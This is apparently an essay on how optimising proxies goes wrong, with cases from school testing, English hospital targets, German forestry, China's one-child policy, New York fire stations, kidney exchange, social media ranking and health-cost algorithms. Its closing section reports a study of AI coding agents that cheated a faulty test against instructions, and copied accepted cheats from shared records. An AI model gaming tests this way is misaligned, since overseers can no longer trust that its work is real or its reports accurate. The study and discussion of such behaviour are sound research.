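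Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by combining two signs. When somebody alters a classroom's answer sheets, scores tend to jump one year and stall or fall the next, because the pupils haven't learned anything extra. The sheets may also contain strange patterns, such as many weak pupils correctly answering the same run of hard questions. In honest classrooms the two signs are largely unrelated, so finding both together is suspicious. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. After the 1996 reform, it rose sharply in low-achieving classes, whose teachers had most to fear, but not in the others.

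Jacob and Levitt's *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports a later check of the method. In spring 2002, the city retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. Scores fell steeply in the classes the method had flagged, while other classes with large gains and classes chosen at random kept their gains.

The retest showed that some teachers had faked their results, but that many of the big improvements were real, at least on that test. It is less clear whether pupils had learned something more general. In a 2005 study, Jacob found that reading and maths scores in Chicago rose substantially after the reform, but that younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state exam. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and put less effort into science and social studies.

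The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made every state test its pupils and penalise schools that didn't improve enough. The stakes were already high in some places, where, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, entire school staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very low scores. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) estimated the law's effect by comparing states that already had similar systems, where the law changed little, with states that had to introduce one. They used a national test that carried no consequences for schools, to avoid relying on inflated scores.

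By 2007 the law had raised the maths scores of nine- and ten-year-olds by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th. The evidence for older pupils was weaker, and Dee and Jacob found no improvement in reading. Dee, Jacob and Nathaniel Schwartz later found that the law had also raised spending by nearly $600 a pupil and shifted teaching time towards maths and reading. The extra money may explain some of the gain, and some may have come from teaching time taken from other subjects. Even so, a gain on a test that teachers had no reason to game is good evidence against the strongest form of premise 4.

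### Hospital waits in England

From 2000 the British government set strict targets for English hospitals and ambulance services, published ratings of their performance, and threatened to dismiss managers who failed. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) collected findings from auditors, inspectors and parliamentary committees. The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by spring 2004.

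Some of the improvement came with harm that the figures left out. Because the four-hour clock started at the hospital door, some patients waited outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Auditors found that nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At Bristol Eye Hospital, staff met a target for new patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 people lost some or all of their sight over two years. The eye hospital case fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model almost exactly, with follow-up care as the unmeasured task.

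Bevan and Hood couldn't say how common such practices were, because nobody had audited the figures systematically. Their cases prove that gaming happened, but don't establish how much of the improvement was real. Carol Propper and colleagues addressed this by comparing England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't publish ratings or threaten managers in the same way. They estimated that the English regime cut the share of patients waiting more than six months for planned treatment by roughly 6 to 9 percentage points. In a 2010 follow-up study, they found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care or by sending patients home in worse health.

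The four-hour target seems to have helped too. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye (2018) estimated that it cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their death rate by 14 per cent. It also distorted decisions, since doctors admitted more people to hospital as the deadline approached. This distortion follows from Premise 4, but on these estimates the patients were still better off.

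### When a target helps

The English results were better than Campbell might have expected, partly because patients care about waits in themselves. A hospital that really shortens its waits has helped its patients, whereas a school that raises its scores has helped its pupils only if they know more. A target is also safer when progress on it helps the unmeasured work, or at least doesn't compete with it for time. Bristol's target for new patients did compete for time, because the same doctors also had to see returning patients.

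Someone without a stake in the result also has to be able to check it. Dee and Jacob could trust their findings because they had a second test on which no school's future depended, and Chicago could retest its classrooms. Campbell described an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors paid to raise pupils' scores taught the pupils answers to questions on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this. A government that attaches rewards to every statistic it collects loses the independent figures it needs to detect such cheating, so it should attach no consequences to some statistics. It can also audit at random, as Bevan and Hood recommend, so that people can't predict which records an inspector will read.

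The strength and shape of the incentive also matter. In Chicago, cheating rose where the consequences were most threatening. A sharp cut-off makes cheating most tempting near the line, because one more correct answer may decide whether a pupil repeats a year, while the next ten change nothing. Satisficing has this problem too, since a standard of "good enough" is a cut-off. People who have reached the standard have no reason to keep raising their numbers, but those just below it have a strong reason to cheat. A smaller penalty that grows with the shortfall would reduce that temptation, and an inspector could ask why a school had missed the standard before imposing the penalty.

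## Cases of planning by optimisation

The targets in Chicago and England each covered part of an existing service. Planners have sometimes gone further and rebuilt a whole system around one number. Critics of optimisation often cite three such attempts: forestry in Germany, population policy in China and the fire service in New York. Kidney exchange is a useful comparison because optimisation has plainly worked there.

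### German forestry

Between about 1765 and 1800, officials in Prussia and Saxony, who feared that they were running out of wood, developed a science of forestry (Scott 1998, *Seeing Like a State*). They aimed for the largest constant volume of wood that a forest could deliver, because the state's forest income depended on it.

The foresters first had to find out how much wood they had. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants across a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, and Beckmann could count the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained. Mathematicians then calculated the volume of a standard tree of each size, and foresters drew up tables of the wood to expect from a stand of a given age.

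Suppose such a table gives a spruce stand 480 cubic metres of wood per hectare at 60 years, 720 at 80 and 850 at 100. The average yield per hectare is then 8, 9 and 8.5 cubic metres for each year of growth, so 80 is the best of the three ages for felling. A forester with 800 hectares can divide them into 80 equal plots, fell and replant one each year, and take 7,200 cubic metres a year indefinitely. These calculations are most reliable when every tree in a plot has the same species and age. Foresters therefore cleared the undergrowth, replaced much of the old mixed woodland with conifers, and planted them in straight rows.

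The objective left out nearly everything else that people did with a forest. Villagers had used it for grazing, fruit, animal bedding, medicines and resin. Scott calls the single-species forest a disaster for them, although they went on grazing animals and taking firewood wherever the foresters couldn't stop them. The objective itself caused this harm, which would have occurred even if the spruce had kept thriving.

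The first crop thrived and reversed the decline in Germany's wood supply. Scott argues that problems appeared in the second crop, about a century later. He quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 per cent of its production over two or three generations. His explanation in *Seeing Like a State* is that the first trees had lived off soil built up by the old mixed forest, and that foresters had stopped the soil from renewing itself by clearing away dead wood and undergrowth.

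Forestry research supports only part of this. The best-known reports of decline came from Saxony in the 1920s. Evans's *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations* reports that growth there had fallen by two quality classes in 8 per cent of plantations, mainly because foresters had planted spruce on sites that didn't suit it. According to Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, the old broadleaved trees on wet lowlands with heavy clay had left root channels that drained the soil, and these gradually filled in. Water then stood in the ground during the wet season, so the spruce grew shallow roots, which dried out in the next drought. Powers also cites a 1975 review which concluded that the declines were often more mythical than real, and that where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation had generally grown better than the first.

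Some of the damage to the soil came instead from farmers raking up fallen needles and leaves as bedding for their animals. Kandler reports in *The air pollution/forest decline connection* that in 1920 the former head of Bavaria's forest administration estimated that this had cut timber production in the state forests by 20 to 30 per cent. That is as large as the whole loss Scott attributes to pure spruce, and it came from a traditional use that the timber tables ignored. Kandler's account also conflicts with Scott's use of the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, for the worst of the spruce declines. The word became popular in the early 1980s, when several scientists claimed that air pollution was killing Germany's forests, but annual surveys from 1984 to 1992 didn't show the dieback they had predicted.

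Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues found in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (2014) that spruce stands added wood 10 per cent faster in 2000 than in 1960. They studied 36 plots in a network that foresters began in the 1870s. They attribute the faster growth mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons, and this boost could hide some damage to the soil. They also excluded plots damaged by storms or bark beetles, the dangers to which a single-species forest is most exposed.

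Such losses have recently been very large. The Thünen-Institut's *Älter, vielfältiger, aber keine CO2-Senke mehr* (2024), a summary of the national forest inventory, reports that Germany lost about 460,000 hectares of spruce, a sixth of the total, to storms, drought and beetles between 2012 and 2022. In 2020, nearly three-quarters of the timber felled came from damaged trees that foresters hadn't planned to cut. The losses depended heavily on the site. SMEKUL (2024), Saxony's environment ministry, reports that spruce has almost vanished from lowland sites short of water but has kept adding wood in the mountains, and that the state's total timber stock is at a historic high.

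A yield table like the one above assumes that a stand survives until somebody fells it. If each stand has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed every year, 55 per cent never reach the age of 80. A forester who planned for that would plant a mixture of species and accept less wood in a good year. The forester would still be pursuing the same goal, but with a better calculation, and Evans doubts that a mixture produces more than the single species best suited to a site.

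Optimising for timber hurt villagers and left forests more exposed to beetles and storms, but it probably didn't cause a general collapse in growth. Foresters also had time to correct some of their mistakes. In the 1920s some of them planted small groups of beech among the spruce in Saxony's Ore Mountains. Nearly a century later, *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022) found young beeches as far as 69 metres from the old ones, and healthier humus up to about 40 metres from the centre of each group.

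### China's one-child policy

Song Jian, the scientist most closely associated with China's one-child policy, was a missile designer. A review in *Science*, reprinted in part in the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), describes him as a Soviet-trained specialist in cybernetics, the control of machine systems. Around 1980, Song's group calculated that China's ideal population was roughly 700 million. The country had nearly a billion people, so the group looked for a birth rate that would bring the population down within a century.

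Their model worked like a guidance system. Its state was the number of people at each age. Every year the survivors got a year older, and the number of births depended on the number of women of childbearing age and on the fertility rate, which was the control that the planner adjusted. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who has written the main studies of the policy's origins, said that the formulas were identical to those for missiles and only the inputs changed (Marketplace, 2010).

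A much simpler version shows why the answer was one child. Suppose that three generations are alive at once, everyone survives to old age, and every adult has children as part of a couple. The figures are in millions.

| | Old people | Adults | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 6 | 9 | 19 |
| After two generations, two children per couple | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| After two generations, one child per couple | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 15.75 |

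If each couple has two children, they only replace themselves, but the population still grows by 42 per cent because so many future parents are already alive. A one-child policy is better if the aim is a smaller population within two generations. It also cuts the number of adults for each old person from 1.5 to 0.5, but this has no weight in an objective that measures only population size. China's leaders recognised the problem, but said in a public letter of September 1980 that ageing wouldn't become serious for forty years.

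The arithmetic was sound and used much the same equations as demographers do, but the inputs were weaker. Greenhalgh points out in the Marketplace interview that China had no reliable population data at the time. The model also left out what families wanted, which is the sort of dispersed knowledge at issue in the socialist calculation debate. Many rural couples relied on children for farm work and for support in old age, and found the idea of having only one unthinkable. Liang Zhongtang made this argument against the plan in key meetings but lost.

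Greenhalgh's *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) traces how Song adapted projections from the Club of Rome, a group that had warned of global overpopulation, and persuaded China's leaders that one child for nearly everyone was "the only way out". Greenhalgh's earlier article, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), likewise finds that the policy's core ideas came from Western science rather than communist doctrine. Greenhalgh may give Song a little too much credit, since the government was already encouraging couples to stop at one child in 1979. Song's projections mainly supported applying the rule quickly and to almost everyone.

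Many demographers doubt that China needed the one-child policy. Fertility had already fallen from about 5.8 births per woman in 1970 to about 2.7 in 1979, during a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. It changed little in the 1980s, then dropped to around 1.6 by the end of the century. Nearly three-quarters of the fall therefore came before the policy. Officials have credited their birth policies with preventing 400 million births, but that figure includes births prevented in the 1970s. The sociologist Martin Whyte and the demographers Wang Feng and Cai Yong rejected the figure in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015). Fertility also fell steeply in Thailand and South Korea, which had no such rule.

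Liang later got permission to try an alternative. From 1985, couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, could have two children if they married late and waited several years before the second. Between the censuses of 1982 and 2000, the county's population grew by about 21 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the country. Evidence from one county isn't conclusive, because people may have moved away for other reasons. But the result doesn't support the claim that only a one-child rule could slow growth.

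The worst harm came from how officials enforced the rule. In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure from officials. A government could have used the same projections to justify free contraception or better pensions instead. Chinese officials had already used coercion in the 1970s, before they had Song's model. From 1984 they relaxed the rule, and many provinces eventually let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, although the projections hadn't changed.

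Still, the two can't be separated completely. Once the leadership had accepted a target that most rural families rejected, it could reach it only by force. A model that compared several policies on old-age support and family life, as well as population size, would have given Liang a stronger case. The modellers were to blame for making a one-child limit look scientifically necessary. The state was responsible for the violence, and it could have been just as violent in enforcing a target based on a guess.

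### New York's fire stations

In 1968, as fire alarms rose rapidly across the city, the New York City Fire Department began working with the RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for military studies. The planners cared about deaths and damage but could not easily predict how closing a station would change either, so they used a proxy, the time the nearest available fire company takes to reach a fire.

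RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) estimates that time from a region's area, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate and the time that companies spend on each alarm. It relies on another square-root rule:

average distance = k × √(A / (N − B))

Here A is the area, N the number of companies, B the average number already busy, and k a constant that depends on the streets.

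Suppose one district has ten fire companies, one of which is usually busy, and another with the same area and hazard rating has only five, which are hardly ever busy. The average distance to a fire is about 34 per cent longer in the second district. If the city closes a company in the first, the distance there rises by 6 per cent but stays well below that in the second. A planner trying to equalise response times would therefore make the cut in the district with more fires. According to a critique on the website of the UFOA, the fire officers' union, the modellers used this reasoning, looking for areas with "favorable response times" where a closure would leave the response as good as in other areas of the same hazard.

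The calculation goes wrong if fires become more common. Once six of the ten companies are usually busy, closing one lengthens the average distance to a fire by 15 per cent. Late arrivals also let fires grow, which keeps companies busy for longer and leaves fewer for the next alarm. The formula works for any value of B, the number of busy companies, but a planner who uses last year's figure will miss this feedback.

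*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others in November 1972. The city also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were likely to be minor, and this change is the stronger part of the modellers' defence. If a district gets four alarms an hour, each lasting half an hour, sending three companies to each keeps six busy, while sending two keeps four busy. With ten companies in the district, the number free for a new fire rises from four to six, and the average distance to the fire falls by 18 per cent.

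Fires nevertheless destroyed large parts of the Bronx during the 1970s. In one South Bronx neighbourhood, only nine of the 836 buildings standing in 1970 were left in 1980, according to New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*. The introduction to *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017) largely blames the cuts that RAND and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study the spread of disease in cities, obtained RAND's reports in 1973 and campaigned against the closures. The journalist Joe Flood takes a similar view in his book *The Fires*. Penguin Random House's page for the book, *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, says the fires displaced more than 600,000 people and attributes all of this to the withdrawal of fire protection on the basis of RAND's models.

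New York's fire company closures do not account for all of the city's fire damage. Fires were increasing before the first closures, which is why the city had called in RAND. Landlords were abandoning buildings, and some paid arsonists to burn them for the insurance. Detroit and Newark lost whole neighbourhoods in the same period, although RAND was not involved there. In 1975 New York came close to bankruptcy and would have cut its fire service even without a model. The six companies disbanded in 1972 were less than 2 per cent of the city's fire companies, though that figure understates the loss to people who lived near a closed station in a district that was already burning.

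Wolfe, in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, calls Flood's facts false or misleading, mainly in defence of the fire chief. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx* blames the modellers for incompetence rather than malice. It says they used a small, biased dataset and ignored the river between Harlem and the South Bronx, and that the city used their report selectively to justify closing fire stations. Flood's book also describes officials sparing stations in neighbourhoods with political influence. If that is right, the city wasn't optimising even by the model's own measure.

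The strongest criticism of the modellers is that they tested their proxy so late. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) compared the distance the first company travelled with the damage in 115,000 building fires between 1968 and 1970. It estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the department sent out its companies, so in most cases a fast response could still save something. These initial findings came out more than four years after the first closures. The closures probably made a disaster worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

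### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give them one but can't, because their blood types are incompatible or the patient has antibodies that would attack the organ. Two such patients can sometimes swap donors. In 2004 the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a way to organise these swaps on a large scale, and later helped surgeons in New England set up one of the first programmes. More than a thousand people a year now receive a kidney through exchange in the United States.

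Suppose that patient-donor pair 1 can swap kidneys with pair 2 or pair 3, and that pair 2 can also swap with pair 4. A hospital that satisfices by arranging the first acceptable swap may match 1 with 2, which leaves pairs 3 and 4 without a match. A programme that maximises the number of transplants matches 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so four patients get a kidney instead of two. The search takes a computer almost no time.

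Larger programmes also allow cycles of three pairs, in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Let x be 1 for each cycle that the programme chooses and 0 for the others, and let w be the value of the cycle. The programme then has to

maximise the sum of w·x, with no pair in more than one chosen cycle

If w is the number of transplants in a cycle, the programme maximises the total number of transplants. It can also give extra weight to children or to patients who are unusually hard to match. Cycles are short because surgeons usually do all the operations in a cycle at the same time, and a cycle of three pairs requires six operations. If the operations were done at different times, a donor could back out once their own relative had received a kidney, and no court would force them to go ahead.

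Even this objective needed correcting, because some matches never become transplants. A late test may show that a patient would reject the kidney, or somebody may fall ill. If each planned transplant has a 60 per cent chance of passing the final checks, and one failure cancels the whole cycle, a three-way cycle produces 3 × 0.6³ = 0.65 transplants on average and a two-way swap produces 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. A programme that counts only matches will choose the three-way cycle, even though it produces fewer transplants on average. The British scheme responded by prioritising two-way swaps, and three-way cycles that contain a two-way swap to fall back on, before maximising the total. Hospitals have also gamed exchange programmes by keeping their easiest-to-match pairs for themselves, and some programmes now reward hospitals that submit them.

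These mistakes are easier to find and less harmful than those of the other planners, for several reasons. The programme needs only a few facts about each pair, mostly from blood tests, and what happens to one pair has little effect on anyone outside the pool. The measure is also very close to the goal, because a completed transplant is most of what the patient wants, whereas a short drive to a fire is only a means of limiting damage. Staff learn within weeks whether a match has worked, so they can change the rules before the next round.

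The objective still omits the health of the donors, who face major surgery for no medical benefit. The theorem about omitted attributes implies that a strong optimiser would sacrifice their health for more transplants. It can't do so here because doctors screen every donor before the pair is entered into the computer, and the donor can refuse at any point up to the operation.

### Scale, reversibility and the power to object

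| Case | Scale | Reversibility | Power to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forestry | Most large German forests | One crop of trees takes about 80 years | Villagers had little beyond evasion |
| One-child policy | About a billion people | The government can change the rule but can't restore missing births | Almost none in public |
| Fire stations | 13 of 375 companies in the first round | Stations can reopen, but burnt homes are gone | Votes and protests, weaker in poor districts |
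| Kidney exchange | Pairs who choose to join | Rules can change between rounds, but nobody can return a kidney | Every patient and donor can refuse |

Scale alone doesn't explain the results. The fire station closures were small in scale but may still have done serious harm in a few districts. A larger scheme does leave fewer places for comparison, and China learned from Yicheng only because that county was exempt from the one-child policy.

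Reversibility depends on how soon planners discover a mistake and whether they can undo it. Foresters who planted spruce on wet clay might die before the second crop failed. China replaced the one-child limit with a two-child limit in 2016, but births soon fell again, and the population began to shrink in 2022. A transplant is as irreversible as any of these decisions, but its risk is easier to justify because each person accepted it beforehand.

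The power to object seems to matter most, because it lets people point out what the objective leaves out. In 1975 residents of Northside, in Brooklyn, occupied a fire station the city was about to close, and after more than a year they got their fire company back. Rural resistance in China also won exemptions from the one-child policy, but only after millions of birth-control operations.

Four cases are too few to prove this. Kidney exchange does well on almost every condition, so it can't show which ones mattered. Because the cases were selected, they also can't show how often planning by optimisation fails. Scott picked forestry to illustrate an argument about states, and Flood wrote about New York because of its fires. Evans notes that even the older research on tree growth may be biased towards plantations that already had problems. Few people write books about rail timetables or power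 grids that planners optimised without incident. To estimate a failure rate, somebody would have to list optimisation projects before knowing how they turned out, and then follow them all.

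## AI systems that optimise social proxies

A social media company has to put together a new feed every time somebody opens the app, so it can't check each one the way a forester or a fire chief can check a plan before anyone carries it out. Instead, it uses an AI system that scores posts and shows the highest-scoring ones first.

### Ranking posts by engagement

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that platforms want to keep people entertained because they depend on advertising revenue, but that this goal is too vague to use for choosing which post to show a user next. Platforms therefore predict engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time, and take a weighted sum of the predictions.

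The weights strongly affect which posts a user sees first. X (formerly Twitter) weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.13. A post that insults the user's political party has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of an angry reply, so it scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.29 and ranks above the photo.

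*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter in February 2023, done to find out what such a system selects in practice. The audit collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 recruited users: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

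The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, which is enough to move a typical tweet from the 50th percentile for anger to about the 68th. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. When Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's choices scored very slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations) but lower among political tweets (0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so for political tweets it raised this proxy while showing users tweets they wanted less.

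Epstein and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts had a correlation of −0.15. People's likes and reposts fitted their values, but their replies hardly did, and for Democrats they went slightly the other way. A plausible explanation is that people reply to some posts to tell somebody they are wrong, and the algorithm treats those replies as a sign that they want more of the same. This explanation rests on little data, since only 149 participants supplied records of their likes, reposts and replies, and Epstein and colleagues say that it still needs a causal test.

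A platform could instead ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by reordering each user's tweets according to the user's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. What people say they want is a better proxy than their clicks for what is good for them, but it may be no better for what is good for a democracy. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, though, while a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

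### Whether the ranking changes people's politics

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether the angry posts an algorithm selects change the people who see them. They ran the experiment during the 2024 US election campaign, and *Science* published it in 2025. They didn't need X's permission, because their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

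After three days without changes, the extension pushed flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added them for others for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift is about as large as the usual change in American attitudes over three years. However, the margins of error are wide, and true effects of only 0.2 degrees would also fit the data. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effects last.

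The experiment also gives some evidence on whether a platform would lose engagement by showing fewer hostile posts. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, which suggests that X could rank hostile posts lower without losing much. But the participants who saw more of these posts reposted 1.07 per cent of what they saw, against 0.52 per cent in their control group. That difference would matter to a company paid by advertisers, but the study was too small to tell whether it was due to chance.

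The main evidence on the other side comes from the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that simply showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Over three months, their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party didn't change significantly. (Facebook users in general saw more news from trustworthy sources for part of this period, so the comparison may have been with an unusually good version of the algorithm.)

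Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a way to reconcile the results. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Users who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed didn't move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If the same thing happens on Facebook, an experiment that removes the algorithm after years of use will find little effect, even if the algorithm had a large one at first.

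This result calls for some caution because the users chose their original feeds, and the quarter who had chosen the chronological one may be easier to influence for other reasons. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect in either direction on how people felt about the other party. So a feed can change those feelings a little if researchers select posts for hostility, but there is no good evidence that X's actual ranking did so in 2023. Engagement ranking is a clear case of a proxy that drifts away from what users value. The measured damage to society is small so far, though seven-week experiments can't detect the effects of politicians and journalists writing for the algorithm for years.

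### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Platform companies want engagement for its own sake, but in American hospitals a proxy did harm even though everyone involved wanted what it was supposed to measure. Many health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complex needs, and use software to pick them. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used program that ranked patients by the likely cost of their care. Sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the program therefore gave them lower scores.

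The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the sample as 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than the others. Removing the disparity would have raised their share of places for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The program predicted costs equally well for both groups, and even a perfect forecast of costs would have had the same bias. Inspecting the inputs wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the program didn't use race. Doctors were unlikely to notice it because they see patients one at a time and the pattern appears only across thousands. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with a second measure, the patients' illnesses, much as economists used a low-stakes test to check whether American pupils had really learned anything.

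In the seven years since that study, researchers have developed ways to find such errors sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible targets, including total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, before anybody builds a full model. It needed data on only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. The method can compare only targets that somebody has thought of and recorded, so it wouldn't find an illness that a hospital had never diagnosed.

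US law has also required health providers, since May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that could lead to discrimination. However, the American College of Radiology reported that cuts and reorganisation had left it unclear how the government would enforce this. In June 2026 the US health department (HHS, 2026) told providers that a court had struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity but that its core protections remained. Separately, HHS has dropped the parts of its older civil rights rules that covered discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent, which is the kind of discrimination a badly chosen proxy produces.

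### AI as a tax planner

Feeds and hospital programs each optimise one service, but researchers have also built AI systems that set policy for a whole simulated economy. The best known is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020. Simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. An AI planner sets their income tax rates and shares out the revenue equally. Both the workers and the planner learn by trial and error, so the planner must adapt to workers who change their behaviour in response to its taxes.

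The planner's main objective was

score = equality × total income

where equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. (It is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, adjusted for the number of workers.) If four workers end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, their total is 100, equality is 0.67 and the score is 67. If higher taxes leave them with 18, 21, 24 and 27, the total falls to 90, but equality rises to 0.89 and the score to 80, so the planner prefers the higher taxes. On this measure, its policies beat those based on a leading formula from tax theory by 16 per cent. They did so even though some workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

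Multiplying equality by income reflects only one view of fairness. The score also leaves out effort. If all four workers put in 50 per cent more hours and earned 50 per cent more, it would rise by half, even though they had less free time. The simulated workers are protected to some extent because they dislike effort and limit their hours, and the researchers also tried an objective that counted effort. But the model has no schools or courts for taxes to pay for, and nobody in it can emigrate or vote the planner out, so a government couldn't simply copy its tax rates. It might still learn from the simulation which loopholes people are likely to find.

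Language models let researchers replace the woodcutters with something closer to people. The *LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) uses language models to simulate up to 100 workers, with jobs and incomes based on US census data. Another language model acts as the planner, proposing changes to the federal tax brackets and learning from the results. This planner also raised total welfare above what the standard formula achieved, and letting the workers vote periodically raised it further. These gains are in the welfare of simulated workers, however. A model playing a nurse may not respond to a tax as a real nurse would, in which case the planner would be optimising taxes for the simulated nurse.

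Governments have been much more cautious about giving authority to AI systems than the headlines suggest. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister and said that it would gradually take over decisions about who wins public contracts. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Even on the most ambitious reading of the plan, Diella would use criteria written by people to choose between bidders, and would have no authority over taxes or what the government buys. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that a national AI system would join its cabinet, but only as an advisory member. In practice, the ranking system of a large social media platform has more authority than either, because nobody approves its choices before they take effect.

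### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A critic could dismiss most of these examples because they involve simple systems. A program that predicts hospital bills has no concept of illness. Language models can discuss illness, fairness and the purpose of a test at length, so perhaps they would detect when a score no longer served its purpose.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a similar case in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check it was faulty, and no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade any trick to get past that test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced whatever the test expected.

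When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of all previous submissions, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated, and without it 4 of 68 did. The task and the rule were the same in both cases, and the sentence described only how the system would judge the agents' work.

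Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Catching cheats was a weak remedy, because even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

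The habit of cheating sometimes carried over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first agent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

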